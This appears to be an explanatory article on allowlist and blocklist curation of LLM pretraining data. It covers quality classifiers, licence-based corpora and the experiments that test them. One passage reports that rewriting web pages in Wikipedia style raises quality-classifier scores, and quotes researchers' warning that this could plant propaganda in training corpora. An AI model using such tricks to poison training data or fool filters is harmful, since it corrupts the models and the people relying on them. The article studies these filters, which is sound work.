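# Allowlist and blocklist curation of pretraining data and their effects on language models

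## Allowlists and blocklists as rules for choosing training text

Pretraining data curation means selecting the text a language model learns from. Developers start with far more text than they want to use, most of it from the web, and select from it in two basic ways. Allowlist curation keeps a document only if it comes from an approved source or if a person or classifier approves it. Blocklist curation removes a document only if it contains blocked words, comes from a blocked site or is flagged by a classifier as unwanted. Many large corpora have been filtered in both ways, so it is hard to tell which kind of filter gave a model its strengths and faults.

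Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The model works through a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little training in answering questions or declining requests. Alignment tuning then trains or steers the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Pretraining takes nearly all the resources. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose base models took more than 90% of the computing. The larger model took roughly 56 days, about 47 of them for its base model. A developer who later finds a fault in the pretraining text has to accept it, patch it in alignment tuning or repeat those weeks of training.

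Most of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) puts each monthly release at 2 to 3 billion addresses. Hardly anyone trains on it unfiltered, because much of a crawl consists of copies, menus, spam and keyword lists, and training on those largely wastes computing time. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, add that the pages may include answers to test questions, and that some popular datasets have turned out to contain illegal material. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering by length, symbols, repetition, spam and language reduced these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

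### The document nobody has judged

If a developer could judge every page correctly, an allowlist and a blocklist would produce the same corpus. In practice, they differ on documents that nobody has judged, which an allowlist drops and a blocklist keeps. Such documents come from sites on no list, contain no listed words, and are of a kind that the classifier's makers did not anticipate. They make up a large part of the web, because there are billions of documents and comparatively few human judgements.

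*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports, which include clear examples of both rules. Google trained its early model BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books without filtering either further, so the only selection was the choice of sources. For ROOTS, the corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM, researchers held hackathons where language-technology communities listed web domains to crawl. The builders of RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, instead compiled a list of sites to exclude.

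### Where the distinction comes from

Computer security has long preferred allowlists to blocklists. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, then at MIT, set out eight principles for protecting information in shared computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, holds that a system should refuse access unless some condition grants it. They argued that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, which is soon noticed, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let in someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

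OWASP's *Positive security model*, a guidance page from a software security foundation, makes the same case in terms of attacks. A program that accepts only specified input stops attacks its developer never anticipated. A list of forbidden input needs constant upkeep, and the developer can never be quite sure it is complete.

The analogy with training text is only partial. No user complains when an allowlist wrongly drops a document, so curators cannot rely, as Saltzer and Schroeder did, on discovering the mistake quickly. The omission shows up, if at all, as something the finished model cannot do. An administrator can list the few functions that an airline's reservation clerk needs, but nobody can list the texts that a general-purpose model needs. A single intruder may also be a complete breach of security, whereas a model learns from billions of documents together, and it takes experiments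 to find out how much damage one bad document does.

In 2023, Stephen Casper applied the distinction to language models in a proposal for "scoping" them, which means limiting a model to the abilities its purpose requires. Passive scoping, which Casper calls a whitelist strategy, leaves the model incapable of anything outside its intended task, for instance by training it only on strictly curated text. Active scoping, the blacklist strategy, removes a specific set of unwanted abilities. The argument for passive scoping is that a model that never acquired abilities outside its task may avoid failures no one has thought of, such as hidden triggers, odd malfunctions or new forms of misuse. Active scoping doesn't address these failures because a developer has to name an ability before removing it.

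Casper raised two doubts about relying on curated data for scoping. A model can probably learn to do harm from text that looks harmless, since many abilities have both good and bad uses. And a model trained only on tightly curated text may be too weak for the tasks people want it to do. The first doubt arises because scoping concerns what a model can do, and an allowlist controls only its training text.

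### Default, attribute and strictness

It is less obvious whether a classifier is being used as an allowlist or a blocklist than it is with a list of sites, because a classifier only produces a score and the developer decides how to use it. Let *q*(*x*) be the score that a quality classifier gives document *x* for its resemblance to a set of examples chosen as good, and let *h*(*x*) be the score that a toxicity classifier gives it for insults, obscenity and threats. For some threshold *t*, an allowlist filter keeps *x* only if *q*(*x*) ≥ *t*, and a blocklist filter drops *x* only if *h*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

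fastText, a small, fast text classifier that anyone can download and train, can be used to choose which text to keep or which to remove. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained it to recognise text resembling good answers to questions and instructions, and kept the top-scoring 10% of web documents. *Dolma* (2024) trained it on forum comments that people had labelled as toxic, obscene or hateful, and used it to remove such text.

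"Keep if *q*(*x*) ≥ *t*" and "drop if *q*(*x*) < *t*" are the same instruction, so the wording of a rule doesn't determine whether a filter is an allowlist or a blocklist. The difference lies in how the filter treats unfamiliar text. A quality filter is an allowlist because a document unlike anything in its reference set will usually get a low quality score and be excluded, whereas a toxicity filter is a blocklist because a document unlike any known insult will usually get a low toxicity score and be admitted.

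The word "usually" matters in that account, because a classifier has no built-in way to abstain and may give an unfamiliar document almost any score. In an example from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the *DataComp-LM* quality classifier, on its own, would approve about nine tenths of the text from a tool that feeds junk to AI crawlers. In the full pipeline, none of that text reached the classifier, because a filter that keeps only text it recognises as the right language removed most of it, and simple rules about the form of the text removed the rest. A classifier's approval is therefore a weaker guarantee than approval by someone who knows the source.

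Any filter, then, involves three choices that are easy to run together:

- The **default** settles what happens to a document that nobody has judged.
- The **attribute** is whatever the filter scores: quality, toxicity, licence, topic.
- The **strictness** is the point at which a score or a match is enough to count.

Albalak and colleagues split filters similarly, into a utility function that gives each document a number, a selection mechanism that uses the number to choose documents, and a sensitivity, which is the threshold. Their utility function corresponds to the attribute and their sensitivity to the strictness. They don't name the default separately, perhaps because it depends on how the other parts treat text that the filter's designers never saw.

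Attributes such as quality and harm are less well defined than their names suggest. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses ten classifiers, six for quality and four for topic. It defines "quality" only as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for later test scores. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) measured toxicity in two ways in C4, a cleaned English corpus made from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. A word list flagged 0.01% of its documents as toxic, and a classifier flagged 5.75%. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because C4's makers had already filtered by word list, and under the classifier method a document counted as toxic if it contained a single toxic sentence.

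Strictness can vary while everything else stays put. The C4 word filter drops a whole page for one listed word. The developers in *From Data to Device* (2026), who built a mainly German model for phones, also used a list of bad words, but dropped a page only when such words passed a set share of its text, so that a page with one stray profanity survived. Quality filters show the same spread. Where the *DataComp-LM* researchers kept a tenth of the documents, Ettinger and colleagues trained a similar classifier on an enlarged reference set, discarded the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic and repeated the best 5% up to seven times. (Their pipeline had a blocklist too, of spam and adult sites, which removed 0.9% of the original documents.)

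A stricter filter leaves less text to train on, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes every filtering decision as a trade-off between the quality of a corpus and its volume. The Beam developers made this trade-off differently by subject. They applied a quality threshold to English and science pages, dropped code only when a low quality score coincided with another warning sign, and used no classifier filter on mathematics.

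In practice, a filter's default, attribute and strictness tend to change together. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven common filters over web text that mentioned named people. Two filters that compared text with good examples removed between 11% and 45% of the sentences, depending on the reference set and the group of people mentioned. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1%. A researcher who trains one model on text from the first kind of filter and another on text from a toxicity classifier has changed all three choices at once, and cannot attribute the difference between the models to any one of them. A clean test of the default would hold the attribute fixed and give both models the same amount of text. Most published experiments do not do this, so their results do not isolate the effect of the default.

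### Wrongly kept and wrongly removed

Filters can wrongly keep harmful or useless text, or wrongly remove harmless or useful text. Two standard measures of these errors are recall, the share of unwanted text that a filter removes, and precision, the share of removed text that was unwanted. In discussing the trade-offs of filtering, Albalak and colleagues call for improving both.

A filter can catch nearly all the text it targets and still flag a lot of other text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms to try to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The blocklist caught about 98% of the dangerous documents in tests, but its precision was only 58% on one test set and 44% on another, so roughly half of what it flagged was not in the dangerous set. An allowlist can also discard good text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025)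 suggests that a classifier like the one in *DataComp-LM* unintentionally gives news articles low scores, because its reference set is mainly questions and answers, while the ordinary web text used as bad examples contains a lot of news.

Blocklists miss whatever their makers have not thought of. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) required a corpus without text about AI systems turning against people. A blocklist for toxic language would have let nearly all of that text through, since a polite essay on the subject contains no insults. The researchers had to write a new list, with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They aimed for it to catch all 230 relevant documents in a labelled set of 529 while removing less than 10% of the training data.

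### A worked example

To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a crawl holds 1,000,000 documents: 900,000 harmless and familiar, 90,000 harmless and unusual, 9,000 harmful in ways developers know about, and 1,000 harmful in ways no one has yet identified. Suppose also that a blocklist keeps 98%, 95%, 5% and 100% of these groups, respectively, while an allowlist keeps 60%, 5%, 1% and 1%.

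| Kind of document | In the crawl | Blocklist keeps | Allowlist keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, familiar | 900,000 | 882,000 | 540,000 |
| Harmless, unusual | 90,000 | 85,500 | 4,500 |
| Harmful, known kind | 9,000 | 450 | 90 |
| Harmful, unknown kind | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 968,950 | 544,600 |

The blocklist wrongly keeps 1,450 harmful documents, and the allowlist only 100. More than two thirds of the blocklist's 1,450 contain unknown kinds of harm, and it would still keep these 1,000 documents even if it caught all 9,000 with known harms. But the allowlist wrongly removes far more harmless documents, 445,500 compared with the blocklist's 22,500, and it removes a larger share of the unusual ones. These make up 9% of the crawl and nearly 9% of what the blocklist keeps, but less than 1% of what the allowlist keeps.

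Some of the difference arises because the allowlist leaves a much smaller corpus. If the developer matched its size by randomly drawing 544,600 of the documents that the blocklist kept, the sample would hold about 815 harmful documents and 48,000 unusual harmless ones. The difference would be smaller but would not disappear.

The allowlist's advantage in the table depends heavily on the assumption that it approves only 1% of harmful text of the unknown kind. That is reasonable if such text looks unlike the reference set, as abuse and spam mostly do. It is much less reasonable for dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm, because a dangerous virology paper may be as well written as any other paper. If the allowlist approved unknown harms at the same 60% rate as familiar harmless text, it would keep 690 harmful documents in all, not far below the 815 in a blocklisted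 corpus of equal size. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the match between the allowlist's attribute and the harm, rather than from excluding text by default.

### What the choice may do to a model

Document counts don't show which corpus produces the better model. Discarding 445,500 harmless documents should narrow the range of subjects and tasks that a model handles well, but if much of that text was of little use, a model with a fixed computing budget may learn more from the remainder. The choice of corpus may also affect how a model handles unfamiliar inputs, which are prompts or texts of a kind that is rare or absent in the pretraining data. The allowlist in the example makes many more kinds of text rare.

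The other two effects concern harm, and a cleaner corpus is not clearly better for either. The first is on the model's ability to recognize harmful content, which is different from its ability to produce it. A model trained on very little abusive language may be worse at identifying it for a moderator. Allowlists and blocklists both carry this risk because both remove most of the known harmful text. The second effect is on later alignment tuning. A base model trained on little harmful text may start with fewer harmful behaviors to correct, or it may have learned too little about harm for the tuning to be effective.

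## How quality classifiers approve text

Nobody can read billions of web pages, so developers who want an allowlist for the open web usually use a quality classifier to approve pages. The classifier's score measures both how much a page resembles good text and how much it differs from the rest of the web. Descriptions of these filters commonly mention only the resemblance to good text, but the difference from the rest of the web may account for much of their benefit.

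Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, call the method classifier-based quality filtering. Their version has five steps:

1. Choose a reference set to stand for good text. It can be far too small to train a language model on. Theirs ranged from about 2,250 exam questions to 6.3 million documents of mathematical web text.
2. Turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar documents get similar lists. They used 384 numbers per document.
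3. Train a binary classifier on equal numbers of reference documents and raw web documents. Theirs was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 384 numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Score a sample of the crawl, and find the cutoff that only the desired fraction *k* of pages exceeds.
5. Score the rest of the crawl and keep the top *k*.

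The raw web documents in step 3 count as bad examples only because they come from the crawl. Nobody judges their quality, and some are excellent. The classifier therefore learns to tell where a document came from, and the developer hopes that origin correlates with quality. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), researchers rebuilt the filter behind OpenAI's GPT-3 from its published description, using 240 million words of reference text and as many from Common Crawl. The rebuilt filter told the two sources apart with 91.7% accuracy, but this figure doesn't measure how well it recognizes quality.

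### Four ways to define good text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the classifier used to filter Common Crawl for GPT-3. It was a logistic regression on word counts, trained to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl from Wikipedia, books, and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The team started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and ended with 570 gigabytes.

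Meta's LLaMA used the sources that Wikipedia's editors cite, rather than Wikipedia articles, as examples of good text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained a linear classifier to separate these cited pages from random pages, and discarded every page not classified as cited. They published little else about the classifier, so the developers of an open imitation had to guess. According to *RedPajama* (2024), these developers extracted 38 million addresses from Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages, trained a fastText classifier and dropped everything that scored below 0.25. That cutoff made their web corpus about the same size as LLaMA's.

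To build FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used a language model's grades in place of a reference set. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Under their prompt, a page earns points one at a time, the first for containing some basic information on an educational topic, the third for being coherent and introducing ideas from the school curriculum, and the fifth for being outstanding teaching material. They focused the prompt on primary and grade school because they did not want the model to favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

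A small model learned to predict Llama's grades from a page's embedding, and the filter kept every page whose predicted grade rounded to 3 or more. This cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. On 50,000 pages held back from training, the small model scored 82% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but the test treated Llama's grades as correct. Filtering also made pages about education and history more common in the corpus, and pages about business, entertainment and travel rarer.

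The small model saves money, because having a large model grade billions of pages is too expensive. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to use a limited number of grades. It groups similar pages into clusters and has a large model grade a sample from each. It keeps a whole cluster if the sample is mostly good, discards the cluster if the sample is mostly bad, and splits it into smaller clusters if the sample is mixed. Both methods judge almost every page by extrapolating from the grades of other pages.

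*DataComp-LM* (DCLM) returned to using a reference set, but with an unusual choice of examples. Its fastText classifier, which used words and pairs of neighbouring words, was trained on roughly 400,000 documents. Half were good examples, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. The other half came from RefinedWeb, a collection of web text already cleaned with simple rules.

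| Corpus | Good examples | Contrast | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | WebText, Wikipedia and books | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Mostly high scorers, with some others admitted at random |
| LLaMA | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Random web pages | Pages classified as cited ones |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that Llama 3 grades highly for teaching | Pages that it grades low | Predicted grade of 3 or more |
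| DCLM | Answers to instructions, simple explanations | Cleaned web text | Top 10% by score |

The choice of good examples, called the reference set, strongly affects how well the resulting language model performs. *DataComp-LM* trained models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on web text selected using different reference sets, then tested them on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The paper's own reference set led to a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for an approximation of GPT-3's set, 35.7 for Wikipedia alone, and 34.7 for an imitation of WebText alone. Every filter kept the top tenth of the text, and every model trained on the same amount. The filters therefore had the same default and strictness, and the differences in score come from what each classifier counted as quality.

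A more sophisticated embedding did not help. In a smaller experiment, a linear classifier on modern text embeddings led to a score of 27.2, compared with 27.5 without any quality classifier and 30.2 with fastText.

### GPT-3's lottery for low scorers

Three of the four filters apply a fixed cutoff. The GPT-3 filter instead drew a new random number for each page and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus its score. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), which reused the rule, describes this as a threshold sampled from a Pareto distribution, a distribution that yields mostly small numbers and now and then a large one. A setting called α controls how rare the large ones are. For a page with score *s*, the chance of admission works out as

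(2 − *s*)^(−α).

Brown and colleagues set α to 9. A page with a perfect score is always kept, and the chance of being kept falls to 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. They wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some unlike anything in the reference set.

The strictness of the rule depends heavily on α. *The Pile* (2021) describes an open corpus whose makers copied the method using their own classifier. It reports that the filter would keep 59% of the crawl at α = 1, 24% at α = 3 and 6% at α = 9. The corpus's makers chose α = 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed.

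Accepting some low-scoring pages at random makes the allowlist less strict, because a page of an unanticipated kind then has a small chance of getting in instead of none. But an unusual good page has the same chance as a worthless one with the same score. If 900,000 pages score close to 0, about 1,800 of them get in, and if most of the 900,000 are junk, most of those 1,800 will be too.

More recent pipelines instead use the score to decide how often to repeat the pages they keep. Ettinger and colleagues found that repeating the best pages several times and the middling ones less often worked better than using all pages above a cutoff equally, for every cutoff they tried from the top 50% to the top 5%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar scheme for English web pages, in which the developers sorted the text into twenty quality tiers, kept the top nine and repeated the best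 of them about twice. Both schemes discard all text below a cutoff.

### What the score measures

An ideal classifier's score has an exact meaning. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of document x under the reference set ("high quality") and p_LQ(x) its probability under the raw crawl ("low quality"). If the classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each, then among all the training documents like x, the share that came from the reference set is

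s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)).

An ideal classifier outputs exactly this share. Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x), and writing r(x) for the ratio p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x), gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1).

The score rises with r(x), so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by the ratio. Training on unequal numbers of pages from the two sources would change the scores but not the order. With equal numbers, *RedPajama*'s cutoff of 0.25 corresponds to a ratio of one third, so a page could pass even if pages like it were three times as common in the crawl as in the reference set.

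A page can have a high ratio because its kind is common in the reference set or because its kind is rare on the web. An invented example with four kinds of page shows how far this departs from ranking by p_HQ alone. (Other kinds make up the rest of both collections.)

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of crawl | Ratio | Ideal score | Rank by p_HQ | Rank by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
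| News report | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 1 | 3 |
| Worked explanation | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 | 2 | 1 |
| Product listing | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 0.11 | 3 | 4 |
| Sonnet | 0.02% | 0.01% | 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |

News reports are the most typical good text in this example, but they rank below sonnets because news is so common on the web. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* suggested that this also explains why a DCLM-style classifier gives news articles low scores.

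The sonnets show that a quality filter can differ from a strict allowlist. Ranking by p_HQ would put every kind of text that is scarce in the reference set at the bottom, as a strict allowlist should. Ranking by the ratio can put a kind of page that is rare in both collections high or low. A real classifier also has few examples of rare text to learn from. If it trained on 200,000 documents from each side, as the DCLM classifier did, its training data would include about 40 sonnets among the good examples and 20 among the bad, and might include no examples of rarer kinds. The DCLM classifier's bad examples came from an already cleaned corpus, so it probably trained on little text like the machine-made junk in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. This may be why, on its own, it would approve most of that junk.

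The formula does not apply to FineWeb-Edu's filter, because its small model predicts the grade a large model would give a text rather than where the text came from. The filter gives higher scores to text that is rare on the web only where the large model happens to grade such text highly.

### Higher test scores, poorer imitation

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether selected text resembles the reference set more closely as the filter gets stricter. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets and many values of *k*. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on each selection, always leaving enough text to avoid repetition, and tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

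Accuracy generally rose as *k* shrank. This held when the reference set was OpenOrca (3 million answers to instructions), KnowledgePile (a million documents rich in factual knowledge), the DCLM combination, or the ARC-Easy questions themselves, which gave the best results. With mathematical web pages as the reference set, accuracy fell again at the smallest values of *k*, probably because the selection was too specialized.

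They also measured each model's loss on its reference set, or how badly it predicted that text. If stricter filtering brought the selection closer to the reference set, loss should have fallen steadily, but it did so only for ARC-Easy. For the other reference sets, loss fell at first and then rose, and it was often lowest at a large *k*. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters raised accuracy on the science questions but produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

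The loss measures resemblance because, for a model that has learned its training text perfectly, it is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the reference set, which measures how unpredictable that text is and which the filter cannot change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference set to the selected text, which measures how far apart their probability distributions are. A rising loss therefore means that the selection is moving away from the text it is meant to imitate. No real model learns its training text perfectly, least of all a small one, but imperfect learning alone would not obviously produce a U-shaped loss curve.

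The four kinds of page in the table show how the U can arise. A filter that keeps everything with a ratio of at least 1 removes the product listings, and the model should get better at predicting the reference set. Raising the threshold to 2 also removes the news reports, which make up 30% of the reference set, and a model that has seen no news predicts them badly. Almost all the remaining pages are worked explanations. They may be excellent preparation for a science exam, even though they represent only part of what the developer chose as good.

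Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern inside KnowledgePile when they divided it into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring part but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. In effect, the filter also selected within the reference set, favouring the documents least like ordinary web text. Those documents also seemed the most useful, since further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, while the same amount of training on the whole set did not.

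For comparison, they tried importance sampling, which draws pages from the crawl so that the mixture closely matches the reference set. In the invented example, it would keep three news reports for every worked explanation. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling gave lower loss on OpenOrca than classifier filtering did, but lower accuracy on the science questions. When the reference set was ARC-Easy, matching it more closely also led to more accurate answers.

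In one experiment, a model trained on web text selected by a quality classifier outperformed a model trained on the classifier's own reference set. OpenOrca is too small to train on alone, so the experiment used a large stand-in made from the 20% of the crawl that scored highest against it. A second classifier, trained with this stand-in as its reference set, then selected the top 1%. Under the same conditions, a model trained on the stand-in reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%.

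The experiment shows that a model can do better on text selected by reference to a collection than on the collection itself, even when there is enough of both. It doesn't show that web pages beat carefully chosen text, since the stand-in for the collection was a fifth of a web crawl. The selection was also stricter for one model than the other, keeping a hundredth of the text rather than a fifth. *DataComp-LM* comes closer to comparing web pages with carefully chosen text. It replaced a third of the training text with sources that developers generally regard as good, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. This raised the score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points, but lowered the score of one trained on the paper's own filtered pages from 31.1 to 29.5.

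### Removing noise or matching the test

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the main value of quality filtering is removing bad data at scale, and they advise against using it to select a tiny "golden" subset. If they are right, an approval filter's gains may come from the text it excludes. The U-shaped loss supports their conclusion, since accuracy rose while resemblance to the reference set fell.

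Some of the paper's other results fit this conclusion less well. For most reference sets, accuracy was still rising at small values of *k*, whereas it should have levelled off once the junk was gone if removing junk were the filter's only benefit. The best reference set for ARC-Easy was ARC-Easy itself. Both results suggest that the filter also helps by moving the training text closer to the test's subject matter. The paper makes a similar point elsewhere, describing classifier filtering as only a way to align better with test scores. It also reports that no single reference set was best on every test.

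Quality classifiers can also favor documents that contain test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, mixed 35 documents of test questions into 99,965 ordinary web pages and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier tended to rank the test questions very near the top, so keeping only the top 5% of a crawl would make such documents about twenty times as common in the training text. *Gaperon*'s own classifier gave them no significant boost. Leaked questions probably do not explain DCLM's results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When *DataComp-LM* removed all the overlap with MMLU that it could detect and retrained the model, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

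Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality in a general sense. They define dataset A as cleaner than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained on B does. This can happen because training is imperfect and clean text is easier to learn from. To check the definition, they shuffled the words in varying shares of the documents, and datasets with fewer shuffled documents were mostly cleaner. But slices of the crawl with higher classifier scores were not consistently cleaner. Models trained on middling slices predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those extremes did, perhaps because the middle is more varied.

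None of these experiments isolates the effect of an allowlist's default, which is to reject text unless it is approved. Every filter kept the top of a ranking, and only the reference set and the strictness changed. The results do suggest that if much of the gain comes from discarding common, recognisable junk, a blocklist that removes only that junk might achieve a good part of the gain while losing less of the unusual text.

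### Rejected pages in Wikipedia's clothes

A quality filter works only if its score reflects a document's content, but a classifier uses any feature that separates its good examples from its bad ones, including irrelevant ones. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained with OpenOrca documents as its good examples had learned to score short text higher, because those documents are shorter than typical web pages. The bias disappeared only when they chose bad examples of similar length.

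In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether writing style affects classifier scores. They had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar Nvidia classifiers.

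| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring originals that pass after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column gives the share of pages that originally scored 2 or less and reached the usual pass mark of 3 after rewriting. One was a customer's notes on a cup of chocolate tea, which rose from 0.52 to 2.76 after the model added a heading and changed "I" to "a user". The 2.76 counts as a pass because FineWeb-Edu rounds scores to whole numbers. In a further test of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas.

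The effect is moderate, since more than nine in ten rejected pages stayed rejected. Some of it may not be error, because the grading prompt includes organization and clarity among its criteria, and a tidier version of a page may deserve an extra point. But the tea notes contained no more information than before. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that someone could exploit the weakness to plant propaganda in a training corpus by writing in an encyclopedic style.

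To find out where the inflation arises, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people grade 100 documents with the FineWeb-Edu prompt, with three graders per document. The human grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, so some of the inflation is already in the grades that such classifiers learn from. The gap may well be smaller for ordinary pages, because the study used documents whose scores had changed most under rewriting. The graders were also master's students on a single course.

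Better labels can correct some of these errors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* tested classifiers on a small set of plainly good and plainly bad pages, including difficult cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. It measured how often each classifier scored a good page above a bad one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 65% for the DCLM classifier and 52% for FineWeb-Edu's. The developers then tuned a language model as a judge until it agreed closely with their own verdicts, used it to label several hundred thousand pages, and trained new classifiers on the labels. A fastText classifier, the same simple type as DCLM's, reached 75%, and one of their own design reached 91%.

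A classifier that agrees with human judgement does not necessarily select useful training text, and *DataComp-LM* had found that human judgements were of limited value for choosing such text. The Beam developers therefore also trained models on the selected pages. To reach the same loss on general web text, models trained on pages ranked by the DCLM classifier needed on average 1.35 times as much compute as models trained on pages ranked by the Beam developers' classifier.

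## Models trained only on approved sources

Some developers approve whole sources, such as an archive, a journal or a website, and try to train on nothing else, rather than judging each page with a classifier. This is the strictest kind of allowlist because it excludes even good pages from unapproved sources. Developers have approved sources for their licence, for their teaching value, and on the recommendation of people who speak the language. The resulting models tend to do well on school subjects and programming. They do worse on trivia or everyday situations, depending on what the approved text leaves out.

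### Approval by licence

Most web text is under copyright, and few of its writers have agreed to its use in training. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, tested whether a capable model could be trained without such text. They collected 7.6 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, patents, court decisions, old books and wikis. Text qualified if it was in the public domain or if its licence let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This rule admits some Creative Commons licences but not those that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

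People often repost copyrighted work under an open licence that they have no right to grant, so a licence label is weak evidence that a work is openly licensed. Kandpal and colleagues accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had granted the licence. For web text, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons marker. On many of these pages, the marker might apply only to a photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered all the content. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 1.1 million videos. They left out text written by language models because it is legally unsettled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce openly licensed text.

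The approved text still needed a lot of cleaning, so an open licence is evidently not enough to make text worth training on. Kandpal and colleagues removed duplicates, badly scanned pages and, from many of the sources, text that toxicity classifiers flagged. For web pages, they also applied the DCLM quality classifier with a very low cutoff. Only 1.8 terabytes remained. Most of the discarded text was code, but wikis outside the Wikimedia Foundation also shrank from 437 gigabytes to 14.

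Kandpal and colleagues then trained a small model on each of the larger sources and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. Patents made up 36% of the cleaned text but only 4% of the final training mixture, while one collection of research papers rose from 10% to 27%. Blocklists and this weighting therefore contributed to the finished models' success, along with the selection of sources by licence.

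### What openly licensed text lacks

Kandpal and colleagues compared corpora by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on their mixture averaged 40.8 over seven tests, higher than models trained on three earlier openly licensed corpora, which averaged between 36.2 and 37.6. A model trained on OSCAR, a lightly filtered web crawl, averaged about the same (40.9), and one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web crawl, averaged 43.7.

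They also trained two larger models, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The table compares them with two Meta models of the same size that were trained on the same number of tokens and mostly without regard to licence.

| Test | Comma, 1 trillion tokens | LLaMA, 1 trillion | Comma, 2 trillion | Llama 2, 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
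| HumanEval (short programs, ten tries) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 |

Comma's lead in the averages comes from programming, which accounts for two of the 11 tests. Without those two, the first Comma model averages 58.9 to LLaMA's 59.9, and the second averages 60.6 to Llama 2's 62.1. These gaps are small given how much of the web Comma's training data leaves out.

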